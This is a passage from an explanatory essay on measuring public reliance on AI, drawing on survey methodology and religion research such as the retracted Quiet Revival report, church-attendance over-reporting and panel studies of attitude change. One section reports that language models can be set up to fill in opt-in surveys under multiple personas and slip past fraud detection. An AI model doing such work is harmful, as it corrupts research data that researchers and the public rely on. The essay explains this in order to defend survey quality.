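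The Annenberg series is harder to explain. It used the same wording on a probability panel, and 1,241 people answered both times. Near-daily use fell by six percentage points in four months, about three standard errors, and the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Use may have dropped because students and office workers had less to ask during the summer holidays. AI may also have become less popular, making people less willing to admit to using it. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. Two rounds can't separate these explanations, but a third in early 2027 would show whether the drop was seasonal.

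The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, designed its Global Pulse to provide repeated survey readings. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson describes a set of questions for people in many countries, updated every two months. The questions cover whether people are turning to AI for personal guidance, how often they notice AI systems and how much they trust them. Jackson started the Global Pulse partly because he thinks AI may cause shifts that no single event marks.

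In the first results, respondents ranked AI chatbots second only to their family doctor when asked whom they trusted to act in their best interest, ahead of faith leaders and elected representatives. They also trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. These are self-reports from one round, so they can't show whether anyone's trust has grown.

Jackson doesn't give the sample size or say how respondents were recruited. If each round had 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, a year of Global Pulse could reliably detect a trend of about six points a year, and three years could detect about 1.4 points a year. Surveys every two months would also help identify seasonal swings. But this calculation assumes that each round reaches the same kind of people, and when that isn't true, a repeated survey can produce a large and entirely false trend.

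### The Quiet Revival

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on two YouGov surveys of England and Wales. Its most striking result was that monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the report widely.

The Bible Society's report, which used YouGov data, said that churchgoing among 18- to 34-year-olds had more than tripled. YouGov's respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members choose to join and earn rewards or points for completing surveys. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared the result with surveys that choose people at random. In the Labour Force Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds in Britain who called themselves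 Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in summer 2025. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of the same age group who were Christian and went to church at least monthly was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

Critics pointed this out for most of a year. David Voas, whose work with Mark Chaves traced religious decline from one generation to the next, called the findings "too good to be true" and said experts had explained why the numbers were likely to be wrong. In December 2025, the political scientist John Curtice published a briefing showing that the British Social Attitudes survey did not replicate the revival. Pew found that, three weeks later, the briefing had received no media coverage.

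The Bible Society would not let other researchers examine the data. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* reports that the society did ask YouGov several times whether the data were sound. YouGov eventually brought in a data security team, which found that the company had never switched on some quality controls for the 2024 survey. The Bible Society retracted its report on 26 March 2026. YouGov's chief executive apologised and took full responsibility.

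The next round of British Social Attitudes was consistent with the earlier ones. NatCen, the research institute behind the survey, reported in *No revival in sight* that 4% of under-35s attended a Christian service at least weekly in 2025, compared with 5% in 2017. Among people aged 70 and over, the figure halved from 18% to 9%. NatCen thinks congregations may look younger mainly because older worshippers have gone.

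The Bible Society still believes in a Christian revival. Its evidence includes rising Bible sales and a 2024 Pew survey in which young British Christians were more likely than older ones to attend church monthly. NatCen found a similar but smaller gap in its own data, and that gap was about as wide before the pandemic. Only 25% of under-35s now identify as Christian, compared with 52% of people aged 55 and over. If young people who rarely went to church stop calling themselves Christian, average attendance among those who still do will rise, even if nobody goes more often. Figures for "AI users" can change in the same way when the mix of users changes.

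*The Quiet Revival* compared churchgoing in YouGov's 2018 and 2024 surveys. The missing controls affected the second survey, so the error appeared as a trend. If both surveys had exaggerated churchgoing by the same amount, the exaggeration would have cancelled out in the comparison.

### What 5% of false answers can do

Suppose 1,000 young people answer a survey question about whether they have ever used AI for romantic chat. The true share is 2%, but 50 of the respondents click at random to collect the reward. Of the 950 honest respondents, 19 say yes. Half of the 50 random clickers do too, which adds 25. The survey result is 4.4%, more than twice the true figure, and most of the yes answers come from people who clicked at random.

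The same 50 people hardly affect a question that about half the population would answer yes to:

| True share | Reported if the 5% click at random | Reported if the 5% always say yes | False share of the yes answers (random clicking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 57% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 21% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 33.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 3% |

Unreliable respondents can inflate estimates of rare behaviour because nearly everyone's honest answer is no, so false yeses can far outnumber false noes. A change in the number of these respondents is enough to create a false trend. If people who click yes or no at random rise from 5% to 10% of the sample between two rounds, reported romantic use goes from 4.4% to 6.8% while actual use stays at 2%.

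Opt-in surveys are less reliable for young respondents. Pew has found that young people in these surveys are much more likely to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, regardless of the truth. In one study, 12% of them claimed to hold a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of respondents aged 65 and over. Some of these respondents may have misstated their age, since panel companies are often short of young members and an account that claims to be 22 might receive more paid invitations.

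If 12% of a sample says yes to every question and true monthly churchgoing is 4%, the survey will show 15.5%, almost exactly what YouGov reported. False answers at the rate Pew has observed would therefore be enough to produce the reported revival. This doesn't show that the same thing happened in Britain, since the submarine question went to different people in a different survey.

False answers can also make two unrelated things look linked. Suppose 4% of young people use AI for companionship, 20% are often lonely, and the two are unrelated. If 5% of the sample says yes to both questions regardless of the truth, 65% of those who report AI companionship will appear to be often lonely, compared with 20% of everyone else. If true companionship is 33%, about the level in the Gallup survey, the gap shrinks to 31% against 20%. Gallup did find more loneliness among young people who used AI as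 a friend. There are good reasons to expect a real link, and the researchers warn that they can't tell which causes which. Before asking that question, it would be worth checking whether the link remains after removing respondents who agree with everything.

### When an AI system answers the survey

Survey responses generated by AI can be harder to detect than those of people who click at random. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that language models can easily be set up to complete opt-in surveys. According to Pew Research Center, his programs could take on multiple personas and evade the fraud detection that survey companies use. Westwood called this an "existential threat" to the results of such surveys.

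A business that could use such programs already exists. Chris Curtis, a market research expert who has worked for YouGov, wrote in his newsletter that many false respondents are fake or semi-automated accounts, run in large numbers by a single person who collects the payments. He also thought that many other companies would not have bothered with the controls that YouGov forgot to switch on.

Standard survey checks work best against inattention. A careless person will miss an instruction to tick "strongly disagree", but a language model processes every line. It will also avoid implausible answers, such as claiming that a 22-year-old student from Leeds pilots submarines.

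AI-written answers may distort a survey in the opposite direction from careless ones. Random clicking inflates rare behaviour and sometimes produces results strange enough to attract critics. A language model answering as a student will presumably give answers that seem typical of students, based on what people wrote before its training ended. If enough answers come from language models, a survey could look sensible and stable from year to year while real students were changing. In a survey about reliance on AI, someone who has an AI system fill in the questionnaire is relying on AI to do so, yet the answers may describe a person who seldom uses it.

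Random recruitment is a stronger defence because researchers invite only the addresses they have chosen, so one person cannot open 200 accounts. A panel member could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, but each false response would use up a real household's place in the sample and earn only one payment.

Researchers can also check survey results against outside evidence. Voas could compare the revival with the large denominations' own attendance figures, which had recovered since the pandemic but were still below their earlier level. Nobody counts how many people confided in a friend last week, but researchers can sometimes check what people say about their AI use against usage logs. Publishing the full data also lets other researchers look for accounts that gave suspiciously similar answers. Pew notes that the full datasets are public for all the random-sample surveys in its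 analysis and none of the opt-in ones.

### What opt-in panels are good for

Researchers usually justify opt-in panels as fast, cheap and able to reach people whom a random sample would rarely include. The speed advantage is smaller than it was. YouGov screened 4,268 people for Elon in five days, but Ipsos interviewed 2,021 members of its probability panel in four. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reports that another probability panel took four days to survey 1,005 people in July 2025. A probability panel is slow and expensive to build, but once it exists, a new survey can go out almost at once.

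Cost and reach are better arguments for opt-in surveys. A student or a small charity can afford one, while few organisations can pay to recruit people at random in 16 countries. Researchers who want to study unusual users in detail also need a large pool of respondents. If 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, it takes about 25,000 random interviews to find 1,000 of them.

Elon's survey used this advantage to find a broad group of 1,000 companion users, but only about 200 of them had used AI when lonely. Pew's random sample, which wasn't screened for such people, contains about the same number who use chatbots for companionship. An opt-in survey that screened only for people who had used AI when lonely could have found 1,000 of them by questioning about 20,000 people, which would take a little over three weeks at YouGov's pace.

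Opt-in panels are also reasonably safe for split-ballot tests. Careless respondents end up in both halves of the sample about equally often, so they usually shrink a real difference rather than create a false one. If 5% of people clicked at random, a true ten-point gap would appear as 9.5 points.

To estimate how common something is, researchers are safest repeating a few questions word for word from a recent probability survey and comparing the answers. Elon's results for advice and loneliness pass a rough version of this test for adults as a whole, but adults as a whole are easier to estimate than young people. *The Quiet Revival* went wrong among 18- to 24-year-olds, so researchers who want to publish a figure for young people need a random sample with enough of them to check against.

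## What people say, what they do and what matters to them

Even with a good sample, researchers can misinterpret people's answers. A man who tells an interviewer that he goes to church every week may be reporting how often he attends, or he may mean that he sees himself as a churchgoer. Sociologists of religion therefore ask separately about practice (what people do), belief (what they think is true) and identity (what they call themselves).

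People's religious affiliation, beliefs and attendance often don't match. Keen (2015) reports that David Voas sorted Britons born in 1970 into seven types. Only 15% had a religion, believed in both God and life after death, and went to services. Another 14% had a religion and both beliefs but didn't go to services, 10% had both beliefs but no religion, and 7% had a religion but neither belief. A survey of affiliation alone would have counted the 7% as religious and left out the 10%.

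### Believing without belonging

*Believing without belonging* (Davie, 1990) gave sociologists a phrase for the idea that people who have stopped going to church may still think of themselves as religious. If that were true of most Britons, falling church attendance would greatly exaggerate the decline of religion.

*Religion in Britain* (Voas and Crockett, 2005) tested the idea with a household panel study and the British Social Attitudes surveys. It found that belief had fallen at the same rate as affiliation and attendance, and that fewer people believed than nominally belonged. Parents passed on only about half of their religiosity, whether measured by belief or by belonging, while children of non-religious parents almost always stayed non-religious.

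Mohler's *Believing Without Belonging?* records that Davie later told an interviewer she was "moving away from that idea". She came to prefer "vicarious religion", in which most Europeans approve of churchgoing but leave it to an active minority. Her critics replied that nobody had shown that such approval was widespread.

The British result doesn't hold everywhere. According to Deseret News (2025), 92% of Brazilians with no religion believe in God, compared with 10% of Swedes with no religion. Researchers therefore have to check in each country whether one measure can stand in for another.

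### How often Americans go to church

For decades, about 40% of Americans told pollsters that they had attended a religious service in the past week. In 1993 Kirk Hadaway, Penny Marler and Mark Chaves compared such claims with actual attendance among Protestants in one Ohio county and Catholics in 18 dioceses. They counted heads at services and in car parks and checked with pastors, according to Religion in the News. They estimated that 20% of Protestants attended each week, compared with the 40% who said they did, and 28% of Catholics, compared with 50%.

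One possible explanation was that churchgoers are more willing to answer surveys. Brenner (2019), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, tested this around Boston by sending interviewers to people who had not responded to an earlier invitation. Those who gave interviews reported attendance similar to that of people who had responded at once. More than half of the people he tried to reach this way still gave no interview, so the test can't completely rule out the explanation, but Brenner thinks it is unlikely to be the main cause. He favours the explanation that many people hear a question about attendance as a question about who they are.

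In a time diary, people can report going to church on a particular day without having to claim to be churchgoers. *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity?* (Brenner, 2011) compared church attendance in diaries and ordinary surveys in 14 countries. In the United States, attendance was 10 to 18 percentage points higher in the surveys, according to Legally Sociable's *New study on American church attendance* (2010). The gaps were similar in Canada and smaller in Europe.

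Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson found in 1998 that Americans' exaggeration of their church attendance had changed over time, so it distorted the trend. *Counting churchgoers* (Gelman, 2006) reprints their abstract, which reports that time-use questions and questionnaires without an interviewer each reduced claims of weekly attendance by about a third. Attendance looked almost constant under ordinary interviewing, but the other methods showed a continuous decline over three decades. Some of the apparent stability that made the United States look like an exception therefore came from what people told interviewers.

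The opposite error is also possible. PRRI's *Americans Significantly Inflate Religious Participation, New Study Finds* compared answers to identical questions asked by telephone and online. Weekly attendance was reported by 36% of the telephone sample and 31% of the online sample. Switching from telephone to web between two rounds could therefore look like a five-point fall in attendance.

Location records from phones don't depend on anyone's answer. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, followed about 2.1 million American phones over 47 weeks before the pandemic and counted visits to places of worship on each religion's main day of worship:

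| Attendance | Survey answers | Phone records |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least monthly | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

The yearly figure from phones is higher partly because it includes weddings and funerals, which the survey told people to leave out. Definitions also explain some of the more striking weekly gap. Pope counted people as weekly attenders only if they went in at least 36 of the 47 weeks, but someone who went in 33 might reasonably tick "weekly" in a survey. The weekly figure rose from 5% to 9% when Pope counted visits on any day of the week, which also brings in parents dropping children at a church preschool.

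The demographer Lyman Stone objected that people leave their phones at home on Sundays and that reception inside churches may be poor. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), Pope answered that 87% of regular worshippers in a survey of 5,000 said they always or almost always took their phones. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pope's phone data had also undercounted crowds at professional basketball games by about 30%.

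Other records suggest that 5% is too low, though probably closer to the truth than 22%. In time diaries from 2019, 19% of Americans attended a service on a typical Sunday. Pope's estimate of 45 million worshippers in a typical week is about 14% of the population. These two figures don't agree, but both are compatible with few people attending every week, since many go some Sundays and not others.

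### Does practice fall before belief?

*The three stages of religious decline around the world*, published in 2025 by Jörg Stolz, Jean-Philippe Antonietti, Nan Dirk de Graaf and Conrad Hackett, proposes that successive generations first attend services less, then consider religion less important, and finally stop identifying with one. As Hackett explains in Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world*, the researchers compared adults under 40 with older adults on each measure, using surveys conducted in 111 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023.

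In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend religious services weekly, and the share is 14 points lower among younger adults, but almost everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important. In the United States, younger adults are less likely than older adults to attend weekly, to consider religion very important and to have a religion. In Denmark, few people of any age attend often or consider religion important, and the main age gap is in affiliation. 79% of older Danes have a religion, and the share is 26 points lower among younger Danes.

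Stolz and his co-authors think that people first give up the parts of religion that take the most time and effort. Calling oneself a Lutheran takes hardly any, so a family can keep doing it for generations after it has stopped going to church. According to the University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*, the whole process happens over generations and often takes about 200 years.

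Some countries don't fit the pattern. Russia, Georgia, Moldova and Azerbaijan had religious revivals linked to nationalism after communist governments had suppressed religion. In Israel, many older people are secular migrants from the former Soviet Union, while many younger ones have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents. The main chart leaves out Israel and 16 post-communist countries, so it shows the pattern in 94 of the original 111 places. Muslim-majority countries and India are still at the early stage, and Hackett says it isn't clear whether they will go further.

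The more basic weakness is that nobody observed a single country through the whole change. As with any single survey, the age gaps could partly be due to ageing, although *Religious involvement over the life course* reports little evidence that people become markedly more religious with age. The researchers also have to assume that Senegal today roughly resembles Denmark long ago. Nuffield College notes that they checked their results using other surveys in 58 countries, including 17 with at least five rounds. Those rounds track change over time, but they cover only a small part of 200 years.

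There is also a problem with the order itself. Suppose that people differ in just one quality, their general religiosity, which follows a bell curve and falls by one standard deviation in each generation. Weekly attendance requires a lot of it, calling religion very important requires one standard deviation less, and having a religion requires another one less. These invented assumptions give the following shares:

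| Generation | Attends weekly | Religion very important | Has a religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 16% |

The biggest gap is in attendance between generations 1 and 2, as in Senegal, and in affiliation between generations 4 and 5, as in Denmark. But only one thing is declining here, and the sequence appears because the three questions have different thresholds. This is compatible with the idea that people drop demanding habits first, but it means the sequence can't show that giving up a practice weakens people's values. To show that, researchers would have to follow the same families or individuals.

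### Distrusting AI and using it every day

An accountant might think chatbots are careless but ask one twenty questions a day because her workload leaves no time for anything slower. Her retired neighbour might think they are excellent but use one only twice a year. Which of them seems the keener user depends on whether a survey measures trust or frequency of use.

The accountant relies on AI, but how much judgment she delegates depends on what she does with the answers. If she checks every figure, she delegates very little. Her neighbour doesn't rely on AI regularly, but if he asked a chatbot whether to sell his house and then did what it recommended, he delegated one of the biggest decisions of his life.

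Researchers therefore need separate measures of how often people ask, how much they trust the answers and how often they follow them. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asks how often people use chatbots and for which purposes, including personal advice, and separately how believable, accurate, trustworthy and biased they find the responses. These questions don't measure whether people follow the answers.

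This matters most for trends. If more people become like the accountant, trust in AI could fall for ten years while reliance on it rises. A researcher who tracked only trust would wrongly report that the public was turning away from AI.

### Would people stop asking friends before they stopped valuing them?

The research on religion suggests the hypothesis that, as reliance on AI spreads, people will consult friends less about hard decisions well before they value their friends' advice any less. No study has established this. It is somewhat plausible because a chatbot is available at midnight and people don't owe it a favour in return, so they could lose the habit of asking friends while valuing their advice as much as before.

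A practice could also plausibly outlast the belief behind it. Someone might decide that a chatbot gives better advice than his brother, but keep asking his brother because his brother would be hurt to be left out.

To test the hypothesis, a survey could ask people in every round whom or what they last consulted about a hard decision, and how much a close friend's opinion would matter to them in making one. As the invented generations above show, if the practice question has a high cut-off and the value question a low one, practice will appear to fall first even when both have weakened equally. Researchers should choose cut-offs so that both measures start at about the same level, say 50%, and announce them before collecting later rounds.

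Several results would then count against the hypothesis:

- Consulting friends holds steady over ten years in which AI use for personal advice becomes common.
- The value that people place on friends' advice falls first, or falls in step with consulting.
- In a panel study, most people who stop consulting friends had already rated their advice lower in an earlier round.

If consulting fell just as fast among people who never ask AI for advice, the predicted order might still be right, but AI would be a less likely cause.

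The order of the two declines is harder to establish than either decline. With two rounds of 3,000 people, researchers can reliably detect a fall of about 4.4 points in one measure. To show that one measure fell further than the other, they would need a difference of about 6.2 points if the two answers were unrelated. They would need somewhat less if the same people tend to score high on both, which seems likely.

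### Reported and recorded AI use

Churchgoing is respectable, so people exaggerate it. AI use has a more ambiguous reputation, because an employee may want to seem up to date to her manager and self-sufficient to her friends. People may become more or less willing to admit to using AI as its reputation changes. If the share of adults who used AI for personal advice stayed at 30%, but the share of those users who admitted it rose from 70% to 95%, a survey would show use growing from 21% to 28.5%.

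Browsing records provide a check on what people say about their AI use. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and her colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the general public, totaling more than 14 million website visits. AI sites accounted for 1% of the students' visits on average and 0.44% of the public's. A few heavy users made most of the students' visits to AI sites.

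The researchers also asked the public sample how often they used AI, and the answers agreed only moderately with the records. People's memories aren't to blame for all of the mismatch. Only Google Chrome users could take part, and the records left out phone apps, so someone who used ChatGPT on her phone every day could have answered accurately and still seemed to exaggerate. A correlation also can't show whether people overstate their use as a group, since it would be perfect even if everyone claimed exactly twice their actual use.

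The share of website visits is a poor measure of reliance because an hour-long conversation about a divorce may count as one visit, while a search for shoes may count as thirty. The study also could not record what anyone asked. Its low figures are good evidence that most people don't spend their time online talking to chatbots, at least in a browser, but they are little help in estimating how many people consult one before a big decision.

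Browser records can also show contact with AI that people would not report as use. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults and found that around six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Pew notes that such data miss some activity, including activity in apps, on work computers that people have not registered for the study, and on pages behind a login.

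Web traffic data have similar limits. The OECD tracks monthly visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from February 2024 to March 2026. These counts can show changes in browser use, but they could fall while total use rises if people move from the websites to the phone apps.

### Donated chat histories

In data donation, people download their own chat history from the provider and give it to researchers. Unlike browser records, these histories cover phone use as well as computer use and include what people wrote. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected 1,252 such histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

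In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of self-reported and actual AI use. Of the Prolific workers they asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the platform. The researchers then matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to records of the studies those workers had completed, and found that 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one.

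Differences between the samples can't easily explain the whole gap. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the donors, about 43% of the whole survey sample should have said yes.

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether embarrassment was the explanation. They gave other workers a list of statements and asked only how many were true, so that nobody had to admit to any particular one. They compared the average count with and without the statement about AI, and estimated that 14% had used AI. That isn't significantly more than 11%, so secrecy made little difference.

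Forgetting seems more likely to me. The donors had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help with two of them in three years may not remember. Only 13.5% of the donors had used it on at least 2% of their studies. If the surveyed weekly users were similar, that would be 8.5% of the whole survey sample, not far from the 11% who said yes. When asked whether they had ever done it, people may have answered whether they did it habitually, much as Americans do when asked about church attendance. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, and the donors may have been more experienced workers with more chances to use AI.

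AI assistance appeared in 1% of the 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that such help isn't currently an existential threat to online research. But their records covered only ChatGPT, and most donors also used other AI services.

The same question can get very different answers on different survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), participants had to say at the end of a survey whether AI had helped them fill it in. Nobody said yes on Prolific, compared with 38.8% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Some of those who said yes may have been clicking at random.

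Group averages tend to agree with logged use better than individual answers do, because people's errors partly cancel out. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis, compared survey answers with donated histories but did not link the two for any individual. It concludes that self-reports give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT but easily miss short, one-line exchanges. That is reassuring for national totals but less so for a panel study, which has to measure whether the same person's use went up.

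Relying on donated conversations has its own selection problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) examined which users of the companion service Character.AI agreed to donate their conversations. Single people, long-standing users and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being were less likely. A study of donated companion chats could therefore overstate how intimate AI companionship is and how unhappy its users are.

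An easier option is to have people check their own records before they answer. The questionnaire in *Safety Nudges* (2026) asks respondents to look over the past month's chat history and then estimate how many messages they sent per day. Researchers never see the conversations, and respondents have less to remember. Some will skip this step, and people who delete their chats can't do it.

### Measuring how far people defer

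Use records show that someone asked, but delegated judgment also depends on what the person did with the answer. For questions with a numerical answer, psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that 40% of the households in her town own a pet. A chatbot tells her 60%, and she settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15 / 20 = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way towards the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored that figure, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

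The formula doesn't work if the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, a tiny adjustment produces a huge weight. Averages can also be misleading. If half the people in a group adopt the advice completely and the other half move halfway, the average is 0.75, the same as if everyone had moved three quarters of the way, as this woman did.

A bigger limitation is that people who delegate most may never form an initial estimate. Asking for one makes them think first, which they may not do at home. A split-ballot test can avoid this by having a random half of the sample answer without advice while the other half sees the advice immediately. If the averages are 40 and 58 and the advice was 60, the group's weight on the advice is (58 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.9. Researchers lose the individual scores but interfere less with the habit of delegating.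 They could repeat the test every few years, telling some people that the advice came from a friend, to see whether deference to AI was growing or people were becoming easier to persuade in general.

Donated chat histories provide a rougher measure from everyday life. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 825,000 exchanges from 300 people. ChatGPT suggested where the conversation should go in about 43% of exchanges, and people followed the suggestion in about 40% of those cases. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

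The number of accepted suggestions could rise this steeply even if people are as choosy as before, because a chatbot that offers more suggestions will have more of them accepted. The share of suggestions that people accept would be a better measure of deference. Many of the suggestions are also presumably trivial, and someone who lets ChatGPT turn a recipe into a shopping list is hardly giving up their judgment.

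Sehgal and colleagues recorded behaviour closer to delegated judgment. In 55% of the submissions with AI assistance, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference. Workers had a financial reason to finish quickly, and such submissions were only about one in 180 of the total, so this isn't evidence that people generally let AI decide what they think. But it shows that researchers can observe the behaviour without asking people whether they do it.

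### Following wrong advice

The most direct test is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. In experiments published in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and offered them an AI assistant that was secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was about 25 points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

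People clearly followed errors that many of them would have avoided alone. But on those figures, anyone who used the assistant this way would do better than without it as long as it was right on more than about 38% of the puzzles. Outside the laboratory, a good chatbot would be right on such puzzles far more often than that. A person who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones may do best by accepting them all, even though that means following all its mistakes.

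The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. If a person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

where each error is the typical size of the mistake. If the woman is usually off by 20 points and the chatbot by 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. By moving 0.75 of the way, she deferred slightly too little. If the chatbot were no more accurate than she was, the best weight would be 0.5.

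So a high weight on advice, or a high rate of following wrong answers, isn't enough to show that people defer too much. A more informative test is whether they accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. Someone who follows 95% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones is using her own judgment to tell them apart, while someone who follows 80% of both is not.

Deferring to a chatbot can be sensible for each person and still be a problem for a population. When a thousand people guess separately, many of their mistakes cancel out, but when they all adopt one chatbot's answer, they share its mistake. The formula also can't be used to work out how much to defer on a moral question, such as whether to skip a cousin's wedding, because nobody can calculate the adviser's typical error.

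A long-running survey of deference would also have to record how accurate the advice was. If the chatbot's typical error fell from 20 points to about 11.5 while people's own stayed at 20, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. An equal rise in measured deference might reflect only that people had noticed the improvement.

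## What studies that follow the same people show

Surveying the same people more than once can show whether chatbot users have become lonelier or whether more lonely people have started using chatbots. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults use chatbots for company in 2026, and 40 of those users (20%) are often lonely. A year later, 400 use chatbots this way, and 120 of them (30%) are often lonely. If researchers questioned the same 1,000 people both times, they might find that the original 200 users still included 40 lonely people, and that the other 80 lonely users were already lonely when they started. The share of users who were often lonely would then have risen by ten percentage points without anyone becoming lonelier. Someone comparing two surveys of different people would see the same rise and might conclude that chatbots were making their users lonely.

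An average can move because the mix of people has changed, which is called a composition change. This happens in whole countries through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones take their place. A panel study follows the same people, so apart from the effects of dropout, any change in its average comes from changes in those people. It can also show whether those changes last.

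### Do adults change their views for good?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of how an adult answers the same question year after year. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is a person's answer in round *t*, and *v*ₜ is the effect of anything that has influenced her since the last round. That effect lasts, because her next answer starts from this one. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed level, *U*, and current influences move her away from it only for a while:

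*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

Suppose a woman rates the importance of her friends' advice at 6 out of 7 in 2026 and at 4 in 2028. If she is updating her view, the best guess for 2030 is 4. If she has a settled level, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is their average, 5.

Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

expected *y*₃ = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

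The number *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and would be zero if people answered at random. The number *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people have settled levels and approaches 1 as lasting changes matter more. The constant *α* is the same for everyone. With *α* = 0, *β* = 1 and *φ* = 0.6, the prediction for the woman is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8.

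They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which ran three panels between 2006 and 2014 and interviewed each one three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions. Most values of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its *φ* was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third round, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

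The number who changed for good was probably about twice as high, because the 129 would include some of them. If *n* people changed for good and half of the others repeated their new answer by chance, then *n* + (257 − *n*)/2 = 147, which makes *n* 37, still only 1.6% of the sample.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method and looked at each panel separately. Of 536 combinations of question and panel, 71% favoured settled dispositions, 16% favoured updating and the rest were inconclusive. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar favoured updating in all three panels.

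Four years may be too short to see people change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer panels, some running for decades, and concluded that adults do change persistently. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the two sides differ much less in their results than in their conclusions. Lersch found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Even if everyone had moved in the same direction, answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question would have shifted by about 3.5 percentage points over that time. Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and also found that lasting change was common but usually small.

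### How soon could AI change adult values?

If 2% of adults permanently changed their view every two years, all in the same direction, the national figure would move by one point a year. Five annual surveys of 3,000 people could just about detect that. In practice, some people would change in the opposite direction, so the figure would move more slowly. If chatbots influence adults' values about as strongly as ordinary adult life events do, the effect will take a decade or more to show up in national surveys. A large shift within three or four years of ChatGPT's release would be very unusual.

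Lasting change is possible. It appeared in the answers to all six questions about gay rights, in years when leading politicians were changing their position and the subject was constantly in the news. AI could become an issue of that kind.

Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government also changed, because the same question was now about a different president. In the panel where Barack Obama took office between the first and second rounds, *φ* was 0.95, compared with 0.57 in the panel that took place entirely under Obama. Answers to questions about trust in chatbots may change for a similar reason whenever companies release much better or worse ones.

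Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in social behaviour lasted more often than changes in private opinion. This gives some support to the idea that people could stop consulting friends before they value their friends' advice any less. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to maintain a habit, as when someone who starts going to a bar makes friends there. A habit of talking to a chatbot lacks that help because no other person is involved.

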